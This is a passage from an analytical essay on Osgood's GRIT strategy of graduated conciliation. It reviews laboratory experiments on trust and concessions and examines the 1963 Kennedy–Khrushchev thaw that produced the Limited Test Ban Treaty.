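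Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, spent much of the next two decades testing Osgood's rules. In *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (1979), Lindskold had 96 people, half of them women, play against a program. In the first ten trials, the program cooperated half the time, which left the subjects unsure of it. In the next ten, it either carried on as before or switched to GRIT, announcing a conciliatory policy and following it, with some retaliation when the subject defected. In the last ten, both programs cooperated every time. GRIT drew more cooperation than the control program.

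Lindskold also varied the order of play, so that subjects chose before the program, after it, or at the same time. Those who chose after it were in the position of Osgood's responder and could exploit a cooperative move without risk. A subject who cooperated anyway must either have felt some obligation to return the favor or wanted the initiator to keep cooperating in later trials. A hostile player could also have the second motive, as in Kydd's model.

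The wording of an announcement also affects cooperation. Lindskold and Finch (1981), in *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, used the same sequence of 50% and then 100% cooperation with 48 subjects. After trial 10, some subjects received a handwritten note that amounted to "If you cooperate, I will," others received a note saying unconditionally that the writer would cooperate, and a third group received no note. The unconditional note drew more cooperation than the conditional one.

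The conditional offer is fairer and gives the subject a clearer reason to cooperate, but when both players choose at the same time, neither can see whether the other has met the condition before choosing. "If you cooperate, I will" therefore leaves each waiting for the other. If the offer is simply "I will cooperate", the subject can check it on the next trial. This supports Osgood's rule that the initiator should carry out its step whether or not it gets an answer.

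Sending either note required no sacrifice, so by Kydd's reasoning a hostile player would have been just as willing to send it. The unconditional note might still have worked by giving benign players a reason to expect cooperation. The program then did what the note promised, so subjects who received the note could see their opponent keep a specific promise, whereas those without a note saw only that their opponent's behavior had improved for no stated reason.

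### Retaliation before reconciliation

One experiment suggests that a measured threat need not undermine later conciliation, although Osgood later came to think that a government couldn't mix threats with promises. In *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation* (Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner, 1976), 60 women first threatened an opponent with a ten-point penalty if it failed to cooperate. When a subject carried out the threat, the opponent responded with a penalty of 0, 5, 10 or 20 points. The opponent then sent a series of honest promises to cooperate.

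At first, the subjects who had been penalized exactly ten points in return cooperated more than those who had been penalized five or twenty, presumably because an opponent who answers a penalty with an equal one is easier to believe than a vindictive opponent and less tempting to exploit than a soft one. The difference faded as the promises continued, which suggests that an initiator with a poor record can make up for it by repeatedly keeping promises.

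Lindskold's result gives some support to A's limited response to B's patrols in the earlier example. But in his experiment the retaliation came before the conciliation, while A had to retaliate in the middle of its program, when B might take it as proof that the program was a trick.

GRIT already includes some retaliation, and making it more like tit-for-tat doesn't seem to help. In a later experiment, 120 people played a prisoner's dilemma with six levels of cooperation against either GRIT or a blend of GRIT and tit-for-tat, and the blend had no advantage over GRIT alone.

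These experiments were small. Lindskold and Finch had an average of 16 people per condition, and comparing two groups of that size gives a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about one standard deviation. Lindskold's 1979 comparison of GRIT with its control was larger, with about 48 people in each group. The consistent direction of the results across experiments is more convincing than their estimates of how much any one of Osgood's rules adds.

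### Cooperation that stops at exploitation

People may cooperate with a friendly program out of self-interest rather than goodwill. In 1975, the psychologists Michael Kuhlman and Alfred Marshello sorted people by how they preferred to divide money between themselves and someone else, then had them play the prisoner's dilemma against various programs. People who cared only about their own earnings cooperated with tit-for-tat, which punished them for defecting, but defected against a program that always cooperated. Competitive people, who wanted to come out ahead, defected against every program.

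An initiator who sees the other side cooperate can't tell whether that side is benign or only fears punishment. If it's the latter and the initiator drops the threat of retaliation, the other side may exploit it. In *The Effectiveness of Pacifist Strategies in Bargaining Games* (1965), Gerald Shure, Robert Meeker and Earle Hansford tested how subjects treated an opponent who made fair demands and refused to use force even when mistreated. Most subjects who had planned to dominate this opponent did so.

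*Peaceful alternatives to asymmetric conflict* (Reddmann, 2024) describes a more recent experiment with 144 people in 72 pairs, each made up of an attacker and a defender. In each of 15 rounds, each player started with 30 units of money. The attacker chose how much to spend on attack and the defender chose how much to spend on defense, and both lost whatever they spent. If the attacker spent more than the defender, the attacker kept its remaining money and took the defender's. Otherwise, both kept what they had left.

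In half of the experiment, the defender could first give the attacker a gift, with no agreement about what the attacker would do in return. Defenders made gifts in 20% of rounds, and the average gift was 8.8 units, nearly a third of what they had. A purely selfish defender should never do this, because a gift shrinks the defender's budget for defense and adds to the attacker's budget for attack.

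Pairs in which gifts were possible spent about a third less on conflict, and both sides earned more. That sounds like a success for conciliation, but the rounds in which defenders actually made gifts looked quite different:

| Per round, where gifts were possible | No gift | Gift |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's spending on attack | 10.2 | 10.8 |
| Defender's spending on defense | 12.5 | 8.1 |
| Attacks that succeeded | 31% | 48% |
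| Defender's earnings | 11.1 | 6.3 |

On average, attackers did not attack any less after a gift, and the small increase in their spending could easily be chance. But defenders cut their defenses by about a third, apparently expecting the gift to protect them, and so they lost more often.

The experimenters didn't choose which rounds would have gifts, so we can't tell from the table what effect a gift has. Defenders might have given most when they already expected an attack. Gifts might also have improved relations in later rounds, which would help to explain why conflict was lower overall. The average also combines very different responses, since some attackers became less aggressive while others used the gift to fight harder. In a second experiment, attackers who generally cared about other people's payoffs were more likely than selfish ones to spend less on conflict after receiving a gift.

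The defenders gave the attacker resources it could use against them and lowered their guard at the same time, and Osgood would have objected to both. So Reddmann's results support Osgood's security rules more strongly than they count against GRIT as a whole.

The two roles were also very unequal. In the version without gifts, attackers earned an average of 18.8 units per round and defenders 6.2. Drawing on his research group's bargaining experiments, Lawler (1992) proposes in *Power Processes in Bargaining* that people use more hostile tactics and fewer conciliatory ones when power is unequal than when it is equal. He also proposes that people become more conciliatory as the total power in a relationship grows. For example, if a union builds up its strike fund while management builds up inventories to outlast a strike, each has more reason to avoid a fight. This fits Osgood's belief that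 two countries able to retaliate were secure enough to take small risks. But Lawler's propositions are about which tactics people choose, and the side with less power may find it especially hard to make a concession that doesn't weaken it further.

### The same proposal from a different author

A concession may not build trust if the responder doesn't recognize it as one. In 1986, Constance Stillinger, Michael Epelbaum, Dacher Keltner and Lee Ross asked pedestrians in San Francisco about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. They described the same plan to everyone but varied who they said had proposed it. When they attributed it to President Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or favored the United States, compared with 80% when they attributed it to an unnamed group of policy analysts and 44% when they attributed it to Gorbachev. They called this reactive devaluation,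 which means thinking less of a proposal or concession because an adversary made it.

It is partly reasonable for people to discount a proposal because an adversary made it. Someone who knows little about missiles may learn more from who proposed a plan than from its contents. Suppose an American thinks there is a 50% chance that a plan secretly favors the Soviet Union. If Gorbachev would certainly propose such a plan but would propose a balanced one only half the time, then learning that he proposed it should raise that estimate to 67%.

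Ross and his colleagues also studied Stanford students who wanted the university to sell its investments in companies doing business in apartheid South Africa. The researchers described two compromises, an immediate sale of shares in certain companies and a complete sale at a later date if South Africa hadn't reformed. Students tended to rate whichever compromise the university was supposedly about to adopt as the smaller concession. They may have reasoned that the university would offer whichever one conceded less. But people may also value what they have been refused more than what they can have, in which case an initiator would make its concession less attractive just by offering it.

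Ifat Maoz, Andrew Ward, Michael Katz and Ross found the same pattern in a conflict with much more at stake than the students' dispute over a university's shares. In a 2002 article, they reported that Israeli Jews liked a real Israeli government peace proposal less when told that Palestinians had written it. So the effect doesn't depend on subjects having nothing to lose.

Devaluation is especially damaging when trust is low. At a trust of 0.1, A's opening step had to be between 20 and 25 tanks. If B underestimates what each tank is worth to A and discounts the withdrawal by a quarter, even 25 tanks look to B like fewer than 19, short of the 20 needed. With any discount of more than a fifth, no opening step works. At a trust of 1/3, the range is wide enough that some opening steps still work at discounts of up to two-thirds.

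One remedy is to credit the other side with influencing the concession. In *Acknowledging the Other Side in Negotiation*, by Ward, Disston and colleagues, students who favored legalizing marijuana bargained face to face with someone playing an opponent of legalization. When the opponent acknowledged that the student had influenced a concession, the student thought the concession was larger, was more likely to accept it and liked the opponent more.

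Osgood told initiators to present each step as part of their own deliberate policy, which leaves the responder with no part in it. A government could instead describe its step as a response to a concern the other side has raised, and still carry it out without a deal. But a rival who hears that its pressure produced a concession may conclude that more pressure will produce another, a risk that wasn't present in the students' bargaining session.

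### Who changes their mind

People who agree on what a concession costs may still draw different conclusions from it. For *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) ran two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear program. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to revise their beliefs. Costly signals therefore pushed Americans' views further apart, though in theory they should have brought them closer together. The researchers attribute this to motivated skepticism, in which people accept information that fits their general beliefs and look for reasons to dismiss the rest.

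Some divergence would occur even without motivated skepticism. Suppose a dove puts the chance that Iran is benign at 0.6 and a hawk puts it at 0.1, and both agree that a benign government is three times as likely as a hostile one to make a given concession. After the concession, the dove should raise his estimate to 0.82 and the hawk should raise his to 0.25. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the gap between them has grown from 50 percentage points to 57. If the hawk decides that a hostile government would have made the concession just as readily, he stays at 0.1 and the gap becomes 72 points.

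So skeptics aren't necessarily biased just because they change their views less, but they are still hard for a government to reassure. In a democracy, it may need the support of the people who are hardest to convince. Kertzer and colleagues conclude that a successful signal requires some knowledge of the recipient's outlook. This adds a demanding requirement to Kydd's model, in which a government already has to estimate how much its rival trusts it.

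People also seem to believe hostile signals more readily than friendly ones. *Quick on the Draw* reports a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans. Respondents accepted the mobilization of a small part of another country's army as a credible sign of aggression, but they did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory.

The security dilemma implies that respondents should have reacted in nearly the opposite way. Frightened governments often mobilize troops, so a small mobilization is weak evidence of hostility, while a large withdrawal is a move a hostile government would usually prefer to avoid. The respondents had one reasonable excuse for discounting a withdrawal, which is that troops can return. But the finding casts doubt on Osgood's original hope that rivals would copy friendly moves as readily as hostile ones. A friendly move probably has to be bigger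 or harder to reverse to get the same attention.

A similar imbalance in what people think will work appeared in another experiment. Subjects played the defense minister of one of two imaginary countries that were both building dangerous weapons. They tended to think that coercion would work better on the other country than on their own. A minister who believes this will not try GRIT, and will be puzzled when his rival responds to threats as defiantly as he does.

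### Starting small and raising the stakes

Economists have tested the graduated part of GRIT more or less independently of Osgood. James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson, in *Building Rational Cooperation* (2006), had people play the prisoner's dilemma twice with the same partner. They kept the total stakes constant and varied how they were divided between the two rounds. They assumed that some people like to cooperate as long as their partner is likely enough to do the same. From this they predicted that pairs would do best with smaller stakes in the first round than in the second, and the results matched their prediction.

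In 2019, Andreoni, Michael Kuhn and Samuelson let the players choose how to divide the stakes between rounds. The players learned to start small and make the second-round stakes larger, but not too much larger. They also gained more when they chose this arrangement than when the experimenters imposed it. Perhaps a partner who chooses to start small also reveals something about his later plans.

The limit on how small the first round should be partly agrees with Kydd's argument that hostile players will imitate benign ones when little is at stake. However, Kydd's range for a trust of 1/3 includes first steps larger than the later stakes, which isn't starting small. Moreover, Andreoni and Samuelson were looking for the division that earned players the most money overall, which isn't necessarily the one from which they learn the most about each other.

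Maoliang Ye, Jie Zheng, Plamen Nikolov and Sam Asher compared different ways of getting to high stakes in *One Step at a Time* (2020). Each member of a group decided whether to contribute, and the contributions paid off only if everyone contributed. Some groups played for high stakes from the beginning, some played for low stakes for a few rounds and then jumped to high ones, and some played for stakes that rose gradually. Once the stakes were high, the groups whose stakes had risen gradually cooperated most successfully.

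The comparison with groups whose stakes jumped suddenly is the most useful for GRIT. Both kinds of groups could build confidence at low stakes, but that confidence carried over to higher stakes better when each increase was small. Presumably, success at one level gave players reason to expect success at the next, while a big jump made them doubt that everyone else would still cooperate.

Nobody in Ye's game could gain by betraying the group, though. A player who expected the others to contribute always did better by contributing too, so the only reason to hold back was fear that others would. Gradual steps seem to be good at overcoming that fear. But against a hostile responder, a smooth record of rising cooperation could make the initiator more confident without making it any safer.

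### From pocket money to survival

Reddmann's subjects received £7.50 for taking part, plus 20p for each unit they earned in six randomly chosen rounds. With stakes this small, their choices may not show how governments that fear annihilation would respond to conciliatory moves.

A benign player should cooperate only if its trust is at least L/(L + G), where L is what it loses if the partner exploits it and G is what it gains if the partner cooperates. In Yoder and Haynes's game, L and G were equal, so the necessary trust was 1/2. If L is 100 times G, the necessary trust is 0.99. Multiplying every payoff by a million wouldn't change this threshold for a player that maximizes its average payoff, so the small sums used in the experiments are less of a problem than the rarity of losses far larger than any possible gain.

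People seem to be more careful with larger sums. In a trust game, one person can send money to another, the experimenters multiply it, and the recipient decides how much to return. Olof Johansson-Stenman, Minhaj Mahmud and Peter Martinsson varied the stakes of this game in rural Bangladesh, where a modest research budget could pay people amounts that mattered to them. They reported in 2005 that people sent a smaller share of their money when the stakes were higher. If governments respond to stakes the same way, a first concession in a nuclear rivalry will be harder to get than one in a laboratory.

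Governments are groups, and Tim Wildschut and colleagues concluded in a 2003 review that groups are generally more competitive than individuals in games like the prisoner's dilemma. Lindskold and Collins did find, in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (1978), that GRIT could draw cooperation from groups as well as individuals, but their groups didn't face pressure from generals, newspapers or voters, as governments do. The distrust in Lindskold's experiments was also shallow, because it came from ten trials with an unreliable stranger rather than decades of hostility. Subjects had no settled picture of their opponent, so they had little to unlearn.

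Osgood's security rules make the experiments more relevant to real conflicts. Because the rules cap L, the initiator's early decisions resemble a game for moderate stakes. In later steps, where one betrayal could be fatal, the subjects' willingness to cooperate is little evidence of what a responsible government would or should do.

Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed experiments, computer simulations and studies of relations between countries. He found that, in both the laboratory and international studies, it was generally effective to reciprocate what the adversary does and to use unilateral cooperative initiatives to escape when both sides are stuck competing.

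This agreement is encouraging because the two kinds of study have different weaknesses. Lindskold could randomly assign people to face a conciliatory opponent, but couldn't make them fear a war. Historians can study leaders who feared one, but those leaders chose when to make concessions, and may have chosen moments when their rivals were already inclined to reciprocate.

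## Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1963

Supporters of GRIT most often point to the summer of 1963. The previous October, the United States and the Soviet Union had come close to nuclear war over the missiles that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had secretly sent to Cuba. President John F. Kennedy later made a public concession that looked a lot like the opening move of Osgood's strategy, and by August 1963 the two countries had signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests. Etzioni, whose "gradualism" resembled GRIT, called the episode "the Kennedy experiment." With no comparison case, though, it is hard to tell how much of the thaw would have happened anyway.

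### Khrushchev's offer of inspections

Khrushchev made the first concession after the Cuban missile crisis, but it achieved very little. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been trying since 1958 to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. They were stuck on underground tests, because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, while the Soviet Union maintained that inspections were unnecessary.

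On 19 December 1962, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that with the Cuban crisis over they could settle the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests. He offered to accept two or three inspections a year, which the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's official history, *Comprehensive Test Ban*, calls a political concession. Inspections were a real worry for him. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position" (quoted in Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003).

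Kennedy welcomed the offer but did not accept it. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said two to four inspections might be enough. In his reply of 28 December, published as *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy said Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. The United States had earlier demanded twelve to twenty, and Kennedy had hoped the Soviet Union would respond to the lower number with a similar move.

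Each leader thought he had made a concession and the other had not, because they were measuring from different starting points. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union had proposed three inspections in 1960 and withdrawn the proposal in 1961. Khrushchev therefore saw two or three inspections as an increase from zero, while Kennedy saw them as a return to the earlier Soviet proposal.

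American and Soviet diplomats met ten times in January before the Soviet side ended the talks, according to an *Editorial Note* by the Office of the Historian at the US State Department. By April the Soviets would accept three inspections and the Americans wanted seven. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that each side hesitated to move further because it would seem to give up something of substance without getting a treaty in return. In the joint letter, which the same office published as *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), they also offered to send senior envoys to Moscow.

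Khrushchev had done almost the opposite of what Osgood recommended. He made his concession in a private letter, as part of a bargain, so no inspector would enter the Soviet Union until the Americans had agreed to everything else. Until then he gave up little by making the offer, and Kennedy could learn little from it. Khrushchev withdrew the offer in July.

### The speech at American University

Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, visited Khrushchev in April 1963 and reported back that Khrushchev found Kennedy's response tepid. According to American University's *Norman Cousins JFK's Historic Peace Speech*, Kennedy asked what he could do to convince Khrushchev of his sincerity. Cousins urged him to give a speech calling for an end to the Cold War and sent him a draft.

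Kennedy gave the speech at American University in Washington on 10 June. He asked Americans to reexamine their attitudes toward the Soviet Union and announced that test ban talks would soon begin in Moscow. To show good faith, he said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. "We will not be the first to resume," he promised, as quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the speech.

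This pledge did not cover underground tests, although *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (Bunn, 2023) describes it as a halt to American nuclear testing until the two sides could reach a treaty. The pledge was also conditional, which makes it closer to tit-for-tat than to the unconditional steps that Osgood wanted and that worked better in Lindskold and Finch's experiment. The condition did less harm here than in the laboratory because both sides could meet it by doing nothing, so neither had to wait for the other to act.

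Kennedy also gave up very little by making the pledge. In August an American official wrote an internal account of the spring's events, the *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, published by the Office of the Historian. He explained that Kennedy had made the pledge partly because his government expected the Soviets to start a new series of atmospheric tests soon, while the United States would not be ready to hold its own until the summer of 1964. The pledge therefore ruled out about a year of tests that Kennedy could not have held anyway, and the Soviets would get the blame if they went ahead with theirs.

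A hostile president in Kennedy's position would also have had good reason to make the pledge. Suppose Khrushchev thought there was a 20% chance that Kennedy was benign, and that 90% of benign presidents and 80% of hostile ones would have made the pledge. In that case, the pledge should have raised his estimate only to 22%. But if he didn't know the American test schedule, he may have thought Kennedy was giving up tests he could have held within weeks, and so found the pledge more convincing than he should have.

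The rest of the speech was probably politically riskier. Kennedy had run for president on the claim that the United States was behind in missiles, and many Americans regarded compromise with communists as surrender. In *John F. Kennedy at American University*, Bostdorff and Ferris (2014) quote a senator from his own party, Thomas Dodd, who had warned in March that concessions on a test ban would "invite the destruction of our country." Two days after the speech, *Test-Ban Talks in Moscow Agreed* (1963), in the New Zealand newspaper Press, reported that the Republican congressman Craig Hosmer had accused the administration of a "soft policy" and of going to Moscow "hat in hand." If Kennedy had only wanted to embarrass the Soviets over testing, he could have made the pledge without asking voters to think better of them.

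Kennedy wrote the speech with his adviser Ted Sorensen and showed it to very few people until two days before he gave it. Sorensen later explained that the State and Defense Departments would have insisted on the usual threats and boasts. Secrecy kept the message clear, as Osgood wanted, but it did not win the rest of the government's support. On 18 June, officials planning future tests made decisions about atmospheric tests overseas, according to a summary in the Office of the Historian's *June 1963*. The pledge allowed such preparations, and Osgood wanted the initiator to keep its defenses. But if Khrushchev had learned of the meeting, he could easily have concluded that the speech was a trick.

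### From the speech to the treaty

Bunn writes that Soviet authorities stopped jamming the American radio station Voice of America so that their citizens could hear the speech, and printed the full text in *Pravda* and *Izvestia*. This was a good signal because a government that wanted its people to go on fearing America would have been reluctant to let them hear the American president call for peace. Any American diplomat in Moscow could also check that the newspapers had printed the speech.

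The main steps up to the treaty were:

| Date | Step | Cost to the side taking it | How the other side could check | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1962 | Khrushchev offers two or three inspections | Little until a treaty, then some secrecy | Not possible before a treaty | Kennedy asks for eight to ten |
| 10 June 1963 | Kennedy pledges not to be the first to resume atmospheric tests | Tests he was not ready to hold, and criticism at home | Monitoring equipment, with doubts about small tests | Soviet press prints the speech |
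| 15 June | Khrushchev orders a halt to strategic bomber production | Bombers he may no longer have needed | Difficult from outside the country | Hotline agreement |
| 20 June | Both sides agree to set up a hotline | Very little | By using it | Preparations for talks in Moscow |
| 2 July | Khrushchev offers a ban that leaves out underground tests | His demand for a complete ban, and worse relations with China | He made the offer in public | American and British envoys agree to negotiate on it |
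| 5 August | The three governments sign the treaty | Any further tests above ground | Each side's own instruments | Parallel steps on arms and trade |

The events in this list were not necessarily responses to the ones before them. Soviet diplomats had accepted the idea of the hotline, a direct link between the two governments for use in emergencies, in April, before the speech. After the missile crisis, even two hostile governments would have wanted a way to avoid an accidental war, so neither side could learn much about the other's intentions from the agreement. It is harder to judge whether Khrushchev's decision to stop building bombers was a response. It came five days after the speech, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, but both countries were relying more on missiles, and he may have been planning to stop anyway.

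The most important response would have been a Soviet pause in atmospheric testing. Bunn writes that the Soviets did pause, without announcing it, but Kennedy was far from sure of this at the time. Another *Editorial Note* by the Office of the Historian shows that on 14 June American officials told their ambassador in Paris of "disturbing indications" that a new Soviet test series was about to begin. A week later, in *Message from President Kennedy to Macmillan, June 21*, Kennedy (1963) reported a second suspicious event near Semipalatinsk, a Soviet test site. He thought it increasingly likely that Khrushchev had ordered small atmospheric tests.

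Kennedy mentioned two possible responses. He could issue a mild statement that more or less accepted small Soviet tests as the equivalent of American underground ones, or he could privately offer to suspend underground tests for a while if Khrushchev postponed his own tests. He liked neither. Macmillan advised him in *Message from Macmillan to President Kennedy, June 22* to say nothing publicly unless the news leaked. Macmillan sensed that Khrushchev was "wavering" and feared that even a private message might push him the wrong way. He preferred to let the envoys raise the subject in Moscow.

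A strict policy of answering every violation could have wrecked the talks if the suspicions were wrong, but if they were right, Khrushchev was already exploiting Kennedy's concession before the negotiations began. Osgood wanted early steps to be easy to verify for this reason, but Kennedy chose one that both sides could verify for large tests and not confidently for small ones.

Khrushchev had been moving toward a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. He mentioned it to the Belgian statesman Paul-Henri Spaak in mid-June and proposed it publicly in East Berlin on 2 July. American officials had expected little from the Moscow talks. Averell Harriman, the diplomat Kennedy chose to lead them, had said on 13 June that if the Soviets were going to refuse, the United States should stay at home or treat the trip as propaganda. According to the August memorandum,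 the limited ban got much more serious attention after the East Berlin speech.

At the first meeting, on 15 July, Khrushchev told the envoys that he would no longer accept even one inspection. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev said American promises not to use inspections for spying reminded him of a cat that promised to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room to watch the cat, Khrushchev replied that it would eat the bacon as soon as the watcher turned his head.

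Five weeks after Kennedy's speech, Khrushchev was less willing to accept inspectors than he had been in December, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the speech had won his trust. He may have been bargaining, or still annoyed about the winter's haggling. But the agreement became possible because the negotiators dropped the ban on underground tests, the part that required him to trust the Americans. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that this removed the need for on-site inspections.

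The envoys initialed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July, and the three governments signed it in Moscow on 5 August. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it took effect on 10 October.

### Why the thaw slowed

Etzioni saw these months as a partial test of his gradualism. Clinton St. Quarterly, which drew on his article *The Kennedy Experiment*, noted that many of the gestures mattered more psychologically than strategically. Neither side made a concession that would limit its later choices. Etzioni could accept this because he expected the early steps to change the mood rather than the balance of forces.

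By autumn the pace was slowing. Etzioni thought this was because the improved mood had raised hopes for further agreements higher than the Kennedy administration wanted. America's allies, especially West Germany, objected more and more bitterly, and the administration was reluctant to make more concessions with a presidential election due the following year.

In Etzioni's account, the Soviets reciprocated American concessions and began to offer initiatives of their own, although critics had warned that they would accept the concessions and give nothing in return. The American government then had to respond or spoil the new mood. If it kept responding, it could lose control of where the process was going.

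On 15 July 1963, Khrushchev proposed a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, a freeze on military budgets, and limits on the forces in East and West Germany. He also suggested that each side post inspectors at the other's railway junctions, ports and airfields to watch for preparations for a surprise attack. Although he distrusted Western inspectors, he was offering to let them onto Soviet territory if the West did the same.

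Kennedy could not easily accept a non-aggression pact because it would have included East Germany, which NATO countries did not recognize, and would have alarmed West Germany. Burr and Montford write that Harriman and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, gave such proposals only lip service and concentrated on the test ban.

Osgood's rules cover in some detail how an initiator should choose its own steps, but they give much less guidance on what to do when the responder starts proposing steps. A responder will naturally propose steps that suit it, and some of these may disadvantage the initiator's allies. If the initiator refuses, the responder may conclude that the initiator was only ever interested in easy gestures. Khrushchev would have had some grounds for thinking this of Kennedy, although Kennedy's need to hold NATO together explains his reluctance at least as well.

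The exchange continued to some extent. In October, Kennedy approved the sale of surplus American wheat to the Soviet Union. The Soviets paid for the wheat, so the sale was hardly a sacrifice, but it drew political objections in the United States, and the Soviets could confirm it when the grain arrived. Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, announced in January 1964 that the United States would produce less enriched uranium and plutonium. On the same day in April, he and Khrushchev announced further cuts in the production of material for nuclear weapons.

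Bunn adds that each side announced cuts in military spending and modest troop withdrawals from the front lines in Central Europe. The governments consulted informally before these steps but did not negotiate them in detail or verify them. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example." Bunn had already criticized Etzioni in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) for missing the steps that continued under Johnson. If Bunn is right, the process slowed in late 1963 but continued after Kennedy's death.

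### Did Kennedy get the idea from Osgood?

Bunn writes that Kennedy's initiative drew on Osgood's ideas and that Kennedy was familiar with *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. The book did reach the White House. Bidgood found it listed in two boxes of Kennedy's papers, and according to one entry, a Harvey Sanford of Ann Arbor, Michigan, had sent it. But presidents receive many books from the public, and the listing doesn't show that Kennedy opened this one.

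However, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. It is hard to believe that Kennedy adopted a strategy of graduated steps without discussing any later steps with the man who coordinated his foreign policy, though he could have read Osgood without telling Bundy.

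The documents offer a simpler explanation for the speech. Khrushchev complained to Cousins, Kennedy asked Cousins what to do, and Cousins recommended a speech. Osgood did not join the social science advisory board of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency until 1964.

Kennedy did part of what Osgood recommended, whether or not he had read him. He publicly announced a new attitude, attached a specific step to it, and kept his nuclear forces. But he had not planned a series of steps that would grow as the Soviets responded, and his pledge would have lapsed if they had resumed testing. No one can say whether he would have persisted if they had ignored him, because they responded. We can therefore learn something from that summer about a single, well-publicized opening move, but very little about the rest of GRIT.

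Clinton St. Quarterly was more hopeful, arguing that if such a poorly planned initiative could cause so much excitement, there must be a great deal of momentum for an initiative strategy to release. That is possible, but the two governments could equally have been so close to an agreement already that almost any friendly gesture would have been enough.

### Would the treaty have happened anyway?

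The missile crisis had given both leaders a strong reason to change course before Kennedy spoke. In his book *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban*, Glenn Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission at the time, traces the gradual growth of trust between the two men to the peaceful end of the crisis. Khrushchev's letter of December 1962 supports this account because it shows that he was looking for an agreement almost six months before the speech.

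But the crisis doesn't explain the timing very well. Burr and Montford note that Khrushchev kept flatly rejecting a limited ban until late spring 1963, and the United States had proposed one as recently as August 1962. Something must have changed in the months before July.

One change was that Khrushchev faced less pressure from hard-liners after Frol Kozlov, a leading opponent of his policies, had a stroke in April, as Bostdorff and Ferris describe. Another was the growing quarrel with China, which was working on its own nuclear weapons and opposed a test ban. According to an *Editorial Note* by the Office of the Historian, Harriman came to think that this quarrel was Khrushchev's main motive, and that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to join the treaty so that China would be alone in refusing. If Harriman was right, Khrushchev had reason to sign whether or not he believed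 Kennedy's speech.

The speech did not cause the talks either. Kennedy and Macmillan had offered in April to send envoys, and the August memorandum attributes the decision to negotiate to private exchanges among the three leaders. Khrushchev had already accepted the talks when Kennedy announced them. Bostdorff and Ferris also report later evidence that Khrushchev had decided to accept a limited ban by the time Kennedy spoke, although Kennedy did not know it. If this is right, the speech cannot have caused the most important Soviet concession of the summer.

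The treaty also required little sacrifice from either side. Together they had conducted more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev told Harriman that more were hardly necessary and that a ban would not stop the arms race. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had insisted in April that the country needed to test in every environment to stay ahead, but they accepted the treaty once the White House met their conditions on further testing and better monitoring. The treaty then made underground tests routine, according to Burr and Montford. Two hostile governments could have signed it and kept competing, so by Kydd's reasoning their signatures were weak evidence of good intentions.

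These facts leave room for the speech to have helped, but they rule out the story in which Kennedy made a brave concession, won over a suspicious enemy and got a treaty in return. Khrushchev had made up his mind but not yet announced his decision, and he had critics at home, in Eastern Europe and in China. A conciliatory speech from the American president gave him something to show them. On 26 July, the day after the envoys initialed the treaty, he told Harriman that the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt and that he hoped Kennedy would build on it. Khrushchev had reason to be polite that day, but he had also let his own newspapers print the speech before there was any treaty. Burr and Montford likewise credit the secret messages first, and then the speech, with starting to ease tensions.

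The later steps may be better evidence for Osgood than the treaty is, because nobody had agreed on them before June 1963. Johnson cut the production of nuclear material in January 1964, and Khrushchev announced cuts of his own in April, though no treaty required it. That looks much more like reciprocation. But Johnson said that the United States should not stockpile more weapons than it needed, so he too was giving up something of limited value. Neither side could inspect the other's plants, so each had to take the other's cuts largely on trust.

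## Soviet concessions that the United States did not match, 1955 to 1987

Khrushchev made large concessions in the eight years before 1963, and Gorbachev made another in 1985, but the United States reciprocated almost none of them. In 1963 the two superpowers reciprocated at least some of each other's concessions, but these were much smaller than Khrushchev's earlier ones.

A responder might leave a concession unanswered for several reasons. It may think that a hostile side could easily have taken the same step, or it may be unable to verify the step. The initiator may have spoiled the effect with hostile behavior elsewhere. The responder may not want the outcome on offer, or may distrust the initiator too much for any single step to matter. These reasons call for different remedies. A bigger concession might convince a responder who thought the first one was too easy to make, but it would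 not help with a responder who doesn't want the outcome.

### Austria, a test that Eisenhower set

The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union had occupied Austria since 1945. In April 1953, a few weeks after Stalin's death, President Dwight Eisenhower gave a speech listing ways the new Soviet leaders could prove they wanted peace, including signing a treaty to end the occupation of Austria. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, called Austria the clearest test of Soviet intentions after Korea, according to *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021), a dissertation on how American officials judged Soviet attempts at reassurance.

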